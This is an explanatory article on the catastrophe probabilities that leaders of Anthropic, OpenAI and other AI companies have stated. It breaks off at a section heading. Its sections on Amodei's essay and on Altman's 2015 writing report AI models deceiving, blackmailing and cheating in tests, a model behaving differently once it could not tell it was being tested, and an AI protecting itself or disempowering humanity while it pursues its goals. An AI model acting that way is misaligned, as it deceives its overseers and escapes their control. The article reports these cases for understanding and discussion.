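# Catastrophe probabilities stated by the leaders of frontier AI companies

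## What a stated catastrophe probability is and who states one

Some heads of leading AI companies have publicly estimated how likely AI is to end in disaster for humanity. Their figures reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, backed him and put the chance above 10% within a decade. On 12 September, the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his percentage. Amodei replied that he now prefers to talk about the choices that would raise or lower the chance, according to the exchange printed in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*.

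A catastrophe probability is the chance a person gives that AI will lead to a civilisation-scale disaster. The informal shorthand is p(doom), with "p" for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong, and newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Doom has no agreed definition, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as "in the eye of the beholder". The narrowest meaning is extinction, the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects with people still alive.

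### What "10%" means for something that has never happened

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes that the catastrophe will happen. An insurer can estimate that a house has a 1% chance of burning down this year by counting fires in similar houses, but there is no record of other civilisations that built advanced AI from which to make a similar estimate.

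The usual way to explain such a number is to compare it with a gamble whose odds everyone knows. Someone whose catastrophe probability is 10% thinks a catastrophe is as likely as blindly drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten balls. Someone at 5% thinks drawing the red ball is more likely. Economists often use bets for the same purpose, which works well for elections but not for human extinction, because no one would be alive to collect.

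The rules of probability still limit what a person can consistently say. For instance, extinction can't be more likely than existential catastrophe, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. But two well-informed people can follow all of these rules and still give probabilities of 1% and 50% for the same catastrophe.

Experience does little to settle the difference. A weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days should see rain on about ten of them, and anyone can check. An AI catastrophe happens once or not at all. Suppose one person gives it 10% by 2036, another gives it 1%, and 2036 passes quietly. The first had put 90% on a quiet outcome and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. (If the catastrophe does come, it favours the first by a factor of ten, with perhaps nobody left to keep score.)

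Scribner says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has himself given a range of 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". He seems right about precision, since the difference between one person's 10% and another's 15% probably carries no information. But the figures are still meaningful, because a gut feeling of 10% is a different belief from one of one in a million and calls for different conduct.

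Some confusion arises because people inside and outside AI laboratories can interpret the same number differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% p(doom) inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. The outsiders have a point, because someone who says 10% only because they are very uncertain has still chosen not to give a lower number. By the urn comparison, they are committed to the same odds as someone who calculated 10% carefully.

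### Four things a figure leaves open

A bare percentage has no definite meaning until the speaker fixes the outcome, the deadline, any condition, and whether the figure assumes precautions.

Scribner notes that some speakers give the probability of literal extinction, while others give the probability that civilisation collapses or that humans lose control over society. A speaker who includes more kinds of events should state a higher probability.

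Hubinger's remark covered a period of ten years, but many others have no time limit. A risk that stayed at 10% in every decade would add up to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so "10% this decade" is a much more alarming estimate than "10% ever".

A condition is something that has to happen first, usually the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks) or of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. An unconditional probability averages over the cases:

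P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, given superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(catastrophe, given no superintelligence) × P(no superintelligence)

A hypothetical person might think that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century, that catastrophe has a 20% chance if it does, and that there is no danger otherwise. Their unconditional probability of catastrophe is then 10%. In an interview, they could truthfully say "20%" or "10%", depending on whether the question assumes that superintelligence arrives.

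Speakers most easily leave out which precautions they are assuming. A figure may be a forecast that already counts the safety measures the speaker expects governments and companies to take, or a warning about what follows if everyone carries on as now. To use invented numbers again, if a careful world with a 2% risk and a careless one with an 18% risk are equally likely, the average risk is 10%, but that average doesn't show how much the risk depends on precautions people can take. Amodei made this kind of objection to Cooper's question.

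Statements about AI catastrophe often combine a condition and a precaution in one sentence. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend), wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Axios quoted the remark alongside several people's percentages. The remark depends on two conditions, that people build superintelligence and that they do so without more robust alignment, but it doesn't forecast either. To turn it into an unconditional probability, a reader would need to know how likely Christiano thinks each condition is.

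Surveys can specify more than interviews do about the outcome, the deadline and the precautions taken. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%, so a minority with high figures pulled the average up. Answers varied widely even though everyone was asked about the same outcome and deadline. Another survey, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, also specified the precautions, by asking about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 on the current path. Scribner charts the results, which run from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. Respondents are unlikely to have meant a 12.8% chance of extinction by misinformation within five years. "Catastrophic" must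 have meant something milder there, so those percentages and Hubinger's describe different events.

### The companies and the people

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook, also builds its own models, as does Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI.

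| Company | Person | Role and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive since 2021 |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark | Co-founder, 2021 |
| Anthropic | Evan Hubinger | Research scientist in 2023; alignment-science lead in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Samuel Marks | Lead for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that may outstrip their supervisors) in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Jacob Coxon | Researcher until September 2026; earlier at OpenAI |
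| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Co-founder, 2015; chief executive since 2019 |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, 2015; chief scientist until 2024 |
| OpenAI | Emmett Shear | Interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023 |
| OpenAI | Jan Leike | Alignment lead until 2024, then at Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Daniel Kokotajlo | Policy researcher until 2024 |
| OpenAI | Paul Christiano | Head of alignment until 2021; board member since September 2026 |
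| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Co-founder, 2010; chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg | Co-founder, 2010; chief AGI scientist |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Chief executive since 2015 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Founder, 2023; co-founder of OpenAI, on its board until 2018 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder, 2004; chief executive |
| Meta | Yann LeCun | Joined 2013; chief AI scientist until 2025, then founder of AMI Labs |
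| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | Chief executive since 2014 |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive of Microsoft AI since 2024; co-founder of DeepMind, later head of Inflection AI |

These leaders have often worked together. Amodei was a research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI before he started Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI together, and Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg. They have heard the same arguments, often from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

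### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit for research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to a short preamble, the statement is meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take them seriously.

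David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single-sentence statement because it could draw wider agreement than a long letter. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Altman did not sign it, complaining that it missed "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the new 22-word statement hardly contained more nuance, but that it left out the call for a pause. The company heads who had not signed the first letter could therefore sign this one.

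More than 350 people had done so at launch, by the count in IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). The organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact. From the companies in the table, the signatories in the Center for AI Safety's list include:

- **OpenAI:** Altman, Sutskever, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, and the staff members Leike and Kokotajlo
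- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei, the co-founders Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, and Hubinger
- **Google DeepMind and Google:** Hassabis, Legg, the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google
- **Microsoft:** the chief technology officer Kevin Scott and the chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz
- **xAI:** the co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu

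Suleyman signed too, as head of Inflection AI, a year before he joined Microsoft. Christiano signed from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

Meta's leaders, by contrast, did not sign the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says this explicitly, although a Meta research scientist and a marketing director appear further down the list of signatories. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, but LeCun was missing, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out.

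Musk, Nadella, Pichai and Clark are also missing from the prominent signatories. Their absence is weak evidence about their views, because the list stayed open after the launch and a person can be worried without signing. The two xAI entries, or at least their job titles, were added after May, since xAI introduced itself to the public only in July 2023. Musk has stated a catastrophe probability well above zero, and many of Clark's colleagues signed.

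Signing the statement commits a person to less than most coverage suggested. A signatory has to believe that the risk of extinction from AI is real, that people can reduce it, and that doing so should rank alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, deadline, or explanation of how AI would cause extinction, and signing it does not commit the signatory's company to anything.

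A person can consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without thinking extinction is likely. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million deaths in expectation, which many people would think enough to justify a global effort. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could therefore both sign the statement in good faith. The signatories agreed only that the risk should be a priority, but the headline of the press release also made a claim about its size, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

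### A number, an acknowledged risk, or dismissal

In September 2025, when an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Few chief executives give a number, perhaps partly because people can compare it with other estimates and it can embarrass them later.

A speaker can also acknowledge the risk without giving a number, as the 2023 statement does. Clark did the same in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, where he said the technology had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet" in some plausible scenarios, NDTV reported. Taken literally, "non-zero" could mean one in a billion or 90%. People who use the term presumably mean a risk large enough to act on, but the audience has to guess how large.

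People who dismiss the risk rarely claim that it is zero. In Scribner's account, LeCun calls every estimate a wild guess and adds that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The 2023 statement also compared AI risk to nuclear war, but the two positions don't strictly conflict, because a less likely disaster can still deserve equal priority if it would be worse or easier to prevent. LeCun and the signatories disagree mostly about whether the remaining risk is worth anyone's time.

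The three labels describe statements better than people. Amodei signed a one-sentence statement with no number in 2023, gave a number in 2025, and told Cooper in September 2026 that he used to talk that way because it was easy.

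## Anthropic's leaders and their 10 to 25 per cent

Amodei gave percentages well before the 2025 Axios interview. He named one in July 2023, six weeks after signing the Statement on AI Risk, and that autumn he gave the range of 10% to 25% that interviewers still quote to him. On the main occasions since then, he has named a figure, accepted an interviewer's or declined to give one.

| Date | Occasion | What he was asked | What he answered |
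|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | Fortune conference, Utah | Whether he is an optimist or a pessimist about AI | "Maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong" |
| 6 October 2023 | An investor's podcast | The probability of an AI catastrophe | 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| 17 September 2025 | Axios summit, Washington | His p(doom) | 25% that things go "really, really badly", 75% that they go really, really well |
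| 10 June 2026 (broadcast) | Bloomberg interview | Whether Anthropic could cause the collapse to which he gives 10% to 25% | He hopes not, and 25% "is too high" |
| 12 September 2026 | CNN interview | Whether he shares a colleague's view of extinction, and at what probability | No figure; the risk depends on the path taken |

### Two answers in 2023

At the Fortune conference, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about existential risks. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported that Amodei sorted the dangers by how soon they would come. He said that bias and misinformation had already arrived, and that within a couple of years people would be able to do "very bad things" with models that were good at science and biology. Models that act in the world by themselves and are hard to stop would come later, and he put existential risk at the extreme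 end of that last group. He advised the audience not to "freak out" about it yet.

Kahn then asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but put the chance that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". It isn't clear what "this" covers. The conversation had begun with existential risk, but Kahn's second question was about AI in general, so "this" could include a disaster well short of extinction. Amodei also didn't give a time frame.

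Amodei was more exact in the autumn on The Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast hosted by a software investor. The episode, *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), has a chapter near the end titled "Probability of AI Catastrophe". The Blaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* quotes Amodei giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

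That is the clearest definition of the outcome he has given with any of his public figures. It specifies the size of the damage but not the cause, so a war fought with AI or a pandemic designed with its help would count if it were large enough. It also doesn't require extinction. The Blaze's own headline nevertheless had Amodei admitting to "a one in four chance of destroying humanity". This left out the lower end of his range and replaced a civilisation-scale disaster with a worse one.

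Amodei said the remaining 75% to 90% was the chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". Taken literally, this excludes futures in which nobody builds the technology, or in which it turns out badly without being a catastrophe. If he meant that, his conditional and unconditional probabilities of catastrophe would be the same, because he would be treating the arrival of powerful AI as certain. More likely he was speaking loosely, near the end of a podcast of almost two hours. In that case, readers can conclude little from the difference between his 10% and his 25%.

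### "Really, really badly"

Amodei gave the 2025 figure when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked for his p(doom). Axios reported that Amodei said "I really hate that term" before answering 25%. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which again left no probability for outcomes in between.

Axios has described VandeHei's question in two ways. Its article defines p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". According to a post publicising the exchange, reproduced in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job*, VandeHei asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". The second question is much broader, and Amodei's answer fits it better.

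Windows Central's headline is broader still, applying the 25% to job losses and security risks. Both came up in the conversation, along with models that learn to cheat on their tests, but neither account quotes Amodei as adding those dangers together to reach 25%. Job losses alone almost certainly don't count towards the figure. In May of that year he had predicted that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within one to five years, and he repeated the warning on stage with VandeHei, so 25% would be a strangely low estimate of the chance of such disruption. He probably still meant roughly the civilisation-scale disaster he had described in 2023, in vaguer words.

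There is little evidence that the move from "10% or 20%" to "10% to 25%" to a flat 25% reflects growing alarm. Axios noted that he had given 25% before, but in 2023 it was the top of a range. He may have become more worried since then, or he may have picked the number that people kept quoting back to him. "Really, really badly" is also a looser description than the one he gave Bartlett, so it could justify a higher number without any change in his view of the danger.

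### An argument without a number

Four months later Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as a warning of civilisation-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention". The essay gives no overall probability of catastrophe. Amodei writes that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and adds that AI might advance more slowly than he expects and that some or all of the risks might never materialise.

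His subject is what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields that can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He thinks it could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. To make the danger vivid he imagines that a country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027 and thinks at least ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would then have five things to worry about:

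- **Autonomy:** the country might have aims of its own and be able to impose them on everyone else.
- **Misuse for destruction:** terrorists or other malicious people might use some of the geniuses to multiply the damage they can do.
- **Misuse for seizing power:** a dictator or a company might control the whole country and use it to dominate the world.
- **Economic disruption:** even peaceful participation in the economy could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth radically.
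- **Indirect effects:** very rapid change could destabilise societies in ways that are hard to foresee.

This list helps readers interpret his percentages because it shows how many routes to disaster he has in mind. Someone confident that AI systems will follow instructions could still worry about the second and third items.

Amodei thinks AI systems could turn on people, but not that they inevitably will. Training them to follow instructions doesn't rule it out, he argues, because training is closer to growing something than to building it, and models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating in tests. Others argue that a sufficiently capable AI must end up seeking power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks this falls short of a proof because it assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick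 up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from.

He settles on a weaker claim that is harder to refute. Training produces many odd behaviours, and some will be persistent and destructive. As models become more capable, the harm from such behaviours grows, perhaps eventually extending to humanity as a whole. A model might take science-fiction stories about rebellious machines as a guide to its own conduct, or take a moral idea it has read about to a murderous extreme. The combined risk can matter even if each scenario is unlikely.

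One of Amodei's laboratory examples supports both his worry and his optimism, because a strange failure appeared in real training conditions and a simple fix removed it. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway and then behaved destructively in other ways, which Amodei attributes to its having come to see itself as a bad person. Anthropic fixed the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help the researchers understand the tasks.

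But a company can only fix the problems it notices, and Amodei concedes that training probably contains a vast number of such traps, some of which may come to light only when it is too late. Testing before release is a weak safeguard, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internals so that it no longer recognised that it was being tested, it behaved worse. Amodei also doubts that well-behaved AI systems would reliably keep the bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the same flaw could appear in many of them.

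The essay gives no percentage, but it loosely limits what his estimate could be. He denies that misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that people didn't intend) is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", but calls it a real risk with "a measurable probability", without saying how anyone would measure it. He also writes that the risks can be overcome and "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. These statements are equally consistent with an estimate of 5% or 25%. The condition he attaches to good odds became central to what he told CNN eight months later.

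### The Bloomberg interview

Emily Chang's Bloomberg interview with Amodei, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), went out on 10 June, though Bloomberg filmed part of it somewhat earlier, before a company conference. According to the transcript, Chang told Amodei that he had "said there's roughly a 10 to 25% chance of civilizational collapse", and asked whether something Anthropic built might cause it. Chang, rather than Amodei, gave the figure, although he is sometimes said to have repeated his 25% on Bloomberg in May 2026.

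"I certainly hope not," he replied. He attributed "that probability" to the technology itself, the existence of many countries, and an economy in which new companies form whenever there is a gap to fill. On this account, the danger would exist even without Anthropic. He compared the company to an airline that sets out to be safer than its competitors. Such an airline might be ten times safer than all of them, he said, and still be unable to guarantee that none of its planes will ever crash.

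Chang pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Amodei agreed that "25% is too high" and said the company's goal is to make the probability much lower.

Amodei could have corrected the range but didn't, so the exchange is fair evidence that he still found it acceptable in the spring of 2026, but poor evidence of a new estimate. The page for the longer cut, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), nonetheless says he "reaffirmed" a 10% to 25% chance of civilisational collapse. "Collapse" was also Chang's word. In the same conversation, Amodei talked about a century's worth of medical progress "if we can get through this", and said that he thinks people will and that he is "increasingly optimistic". If his optimism really was increasing, his private estimate may already have been lower than the range he left uncorrected.

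### What he told CNN

In September, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's remark, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he shared their assessment of the extinction risk and what probability he would assign, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could ...*.

Amodei began by saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In his telling, Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the speed of the whole industry. That is a generous summary of a resignation post which says of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", in the text NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reproduces. (Both can be true, since the most responsible company in an industry may still be irresponsible.)

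He then called figures like Hubinger's "unconditional probabilities" and said he used to talk that way because it was easy. The outlets punctuate his next words differently. In DNA India's *Can AI threaten human survival?* and Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he says he sees some chance of things going wrong, then adds in a separate sentence, "But it's not all that high." Printed that way, his words read as a new and fairly reassuring estimate. NDTV Profit prints a single sentence, in which percentages were "an easy way to express" his belief that there is some chance of trouble, "but it's not all that high". In that version, he is explaining what his old percentages were meant to convey, and "not all that high" describes the 10% to 25% he had been quoting for three years.

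The transcribers' full stops don't show which of the two versions is right. NDTV Profit's version is more grammatical, because "an easy way to express" needs an object. It also doesn't have him casually lowering his estimate in the same answer in which he sided with Coxon.

He preferred to say that the future "forks into different paths". If people take the right paths, he said, the chance of something going wrong is very low, but if they take the wrong one, it "could be even higher than that". "That" refers to a 10% chance, which he had just given as an example of the kind of statement he wanted to avoid because it sounds like "a roll of the dice". The 10%, perhaps prompted by Hubinger's figure, is therefore not his new p(doom). He said the right path requires the industry, and to some extent the world, to cooperate, but that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge and make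 the probability of disaster very high again.

Amodei's answer could be a lower estimate, a new way of presenting the old one, or a retreat from being quoted. A lower estimate is the least likely, because he would have to think that people will probably take the right paths, and he was not saying so that week. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he admitted that he hadn't fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like, and called it "a warning sign that we need to slow down". He thought an international speed limit on AI would be very difficult to agree on: "I don't know if it's possible, but we should try." In an essay published the same weekend, he urged the whole industry to slow down.

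The conditional framing wasn't entirely new either. In 2023, after giving his 10% or 20% estimate, he said it was "incumbent on us" to prevent the bad outcome, and the January essay made its good odds conditional on decisive action. In September he kept the condition but dropped the overall figure. The condition shows what would lower the risk, but "very low" could mean 1% or one in a million, and he didn't say how likely he thinks the right path is. His answer is therefore too vague for anyone to work out an overall risk from it or later show that he was wrong.

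Two follow-up questions would show which explanation is right. The first is the one he answered on the podcast in 2023, about catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. If he now said 5%, his estimate would have fallen. The second is how likely the industry is to take the right path on its present course. If he put a number on "very low", he would have replaced one figure with several more informative ones. If he refused to answer either question, "retreat" would be the right word. On the present evidence, he has changed how he presents the risk, and the new presentation is harder to quote against him.

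### His colleagues

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is probably more pessimistic than Amodei's 25%, because it covers only human extinction within the next ten years, while Amodei's figures cover any civilisation-scale catastrophe at any time. Everything Hubinger counts would also count for Amodei, so Hubinger's probability for the broader event must be above 10% too, and perhaps far above it.

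Axios quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The "we" includes his colleagues, though he gives the percentage only as his own. He added that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. This may be more important than his 10% estimate, which outsiders cannot check, because as leader of Anthropic's alignment-science team he is well placed to know whether the company has a plan.

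Clark has avoided percentages. In his Oxford lecture in May 2026 he spoke of a "non-zero chance" of everyone dying, which is compatible with any of the figures above. According to Windows Central, when VandeHei asked at the 2025 summit whether Anthropic feared that it was creating a monster, Clark answered, "We worry a lot about that." He said this was why Anthropic had invested in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. He likened the method to a brain scan that would let the company see what motivates a model and retrain it if necessary. Kaplan signed the 2023 statement, which includes no probability.

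So Anthropic has no agreed number. Its chief executive and the head of its alignment-science team estimated the chances of different outcomes by different deadlines. In the same week of September, one of them volunteered a percentage and the other explained why he no longer gives them.

### The case that good choices can make the risk small

Amodei's position is more coherent than his critics sometimes suggest. They see a contradiction, arguing that he should stop if the risk is as high as he says, and should stop frightening people if it is safe to continue. In his own terms, the position is roughly as follows.

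Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, because the methods are widely known and the commercial and military rewards are enormous. It is dangerous because nobody can yet reliably predict how a trained model will behave, but nothing about the technology makes disaster inevitable. Companies have found and corrected particular failures, and they can search for others with better tests and tools for examining the models' internals. Haste and rivalry cause most of the danger by leading companies to release systems before anyone understands them, and cooperation can reduce both. A ban would give up medical cures and other great benefits, and, as Amodei told CBS News, other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. The sensible policy is to keep building at a pace that safety work can match, under outside inspection, and to persuade or compel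 everyone else to do the same.

On this view, someone can state a high probability of catastrophe and still be hopeful. A doctor might tell a patient that an untreated infection is often fatal and that treatment nearly always works, so that the patient takes the treatment. Amodei describes his own warning in the same way. "My message is definitely not 'doom is coming,'" he told Chang. He wanted people to see the danger in time to respond.

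The argument depends heavily on what other companies do, which the airline comparison obscures. Unlike passengers, who can choose the safe airline, everyone on Earth is exposed to the least careful AI developer. If five companies each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 9.6%. If one of them became ten times safer, the total would fall only to about 7.9%. To reduce it much further, the safer company would have to change the behaviour of the other four.

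Amodei accepts this. In the longer Bloomberg interview he said that the trustworthy companies should agree on standards and leave the rest little choice but to adopt them, and that Anthropic can pull others along because it leads commercially. He thinks the company's actions lower the overall probability of catastrophe more than they raise it. This is an empirical claim that is difficult to test. A leading company can set an example for its rivals but also give them a reason to hurry.

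Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is harder to reconcile with Amodei's position. The doctor in the comparison has a treatment that works. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, careful testing and cooperation between companies can give researchers time to find a method, but can't alone make a superintelligence safe to build. The chance of disaster on the right path would be "very low" only if researchers find that method before anyone builds superintelligence, or if everyone holds off until they do. Amodei could reply that the early models also looked unmanageable in ways that later proved fixable, and that a plan will come from work on today's models. He may be right, but his optimism then depends partly on a discovery that hasn't been made yet, as well as on good choices.

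## OpenAI's leaders, from the 2015 warnings to 2026

Sam Altman warned publicly about AI before OpenAI existed, but he avoids giving percentages. When Fortune asked him in September 2026 about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. Readers can judge how worried he is only from his wording, which was alarmed in 2015, mostly cheerful in 2024 and 2025, and alarmed again in the second half of 2026.

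### The blog essays and the joke

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, explained on his personal blog why people should fear machines smarter than themselves. He called such machines "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015).

In that sentence, Altman ranked threats without giving a probability for any of them. He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills, were more certain to happen. He put AI first because it could kill every human, which a virus probably wouldn't. Someone who gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction could have written the same sentence if they gave every other threat a lower chance.

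He argued that an indifferent machine was a more probable danger than an evil one. It could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people need. He compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without any ill will towards bacteria. Developers usually give a program something to optimise, and he had learned as a student that programs often do so in ways nobody predicted. Survival would help with many goals, so a program might come to protect itself even if nobody had asked it to.

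Altman wrote that surviving the arrival of such machines "may not be possible". He couldn't say whether they were ten or a hundred years away, partly because software that improves itself might seem to progress slowly and then "all of a sudden go vertical". In a second essay, he called for governments to regulate their development. He suggested that beyond a certain checkpoint, developers might have to use only computers cut off from any network. He wasn't very optimistic that such rules would prevent anything except accidents.

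In June 2015, Sam Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime, a remark that people still quote against him. This wording comes from Business Insider, as quoted by Galef (2015) in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* quotes him slightly differently, with "probably" instead of "probably most likely" and the companies "created with serious machine learning".

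Taken literally, either version puts the probability of the end of the world above 50%, which would be the highest estimate he has ever given, but it almost certainly isn't an estimate. Altman was speaking on stage at an Airbnb conference, in an interview that also covered a financial bubble and why people would rather live near a coal plant than a nuclear one, according to Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015). Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged the line "at least partially in jest". But his worry was real. At the same event he said that, in Barack Obama's place, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research.

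### "Lights out" and the Senate

Fears like these helped motivate the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI's founders thought a non-profit was the most trustworthy body to build AGI. Altman and the company later decided it was safest to release the technology to many people early, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws.

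In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman at an event for investors for his best and worst cases for AI. He said the best case was so good that describing it would make him sound crazy, and the worst was "lights out for all of us". He added that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse. "Lights out" plainly means extinction or something close to it, but the phrase doesn't indicate how likely that is.

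Altman was vaguer before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the 2015 sentence about humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Pressed again, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He proposed a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability.

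At the Senate hearing, Altman was invited to discuss extinction on national television but did not. That is some evidence against the view that he was trying to frighten senators into giving him favourable rules. Two weeks later he signed the Statement on AI Risk, which explicitly mentions extinction.

Between the two, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist, published a joint post on superintelligence. They wrote that such systems would have "power beyond any technology yet created", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They wanted the public to decide democratically what limits to set, and wanted strict oversight only for the most powerful systems, warning that holding much weaker ones to similar standards would weaken that oversight. They defended building superintelligence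 despite the danger, partly because they thought stopping it would also be risky and difficult.

Sutskever went further that July, in a post with Jan Leike announcing a team to work on the problem. He wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and might arrive within the decade, but he gave no percentage. He and Leike conceded that nobody had a way to steer or control such a system. Three years later, after much more research at both companies, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for doing so.

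Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, put the probability of AI doom at 5% to 50% on The Logan Bartlett Show in June 2023. He had no post at OpenAI then, so it is misleading to quote the range as the view of an OpenAI chief executive, as people often do. OpenAI's board made him interim chief executive on the night of 19 November, after dismissing Altman, and within three days Altman had agreed terms for his return.

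Shear's range is also too wide to be very informative. It runs from odds of 19 to 1 against doom, at 5%, to even odds, at 50%. The low end is still high by the standards of any other industry, which may have been his point.

### Three cheerful essays

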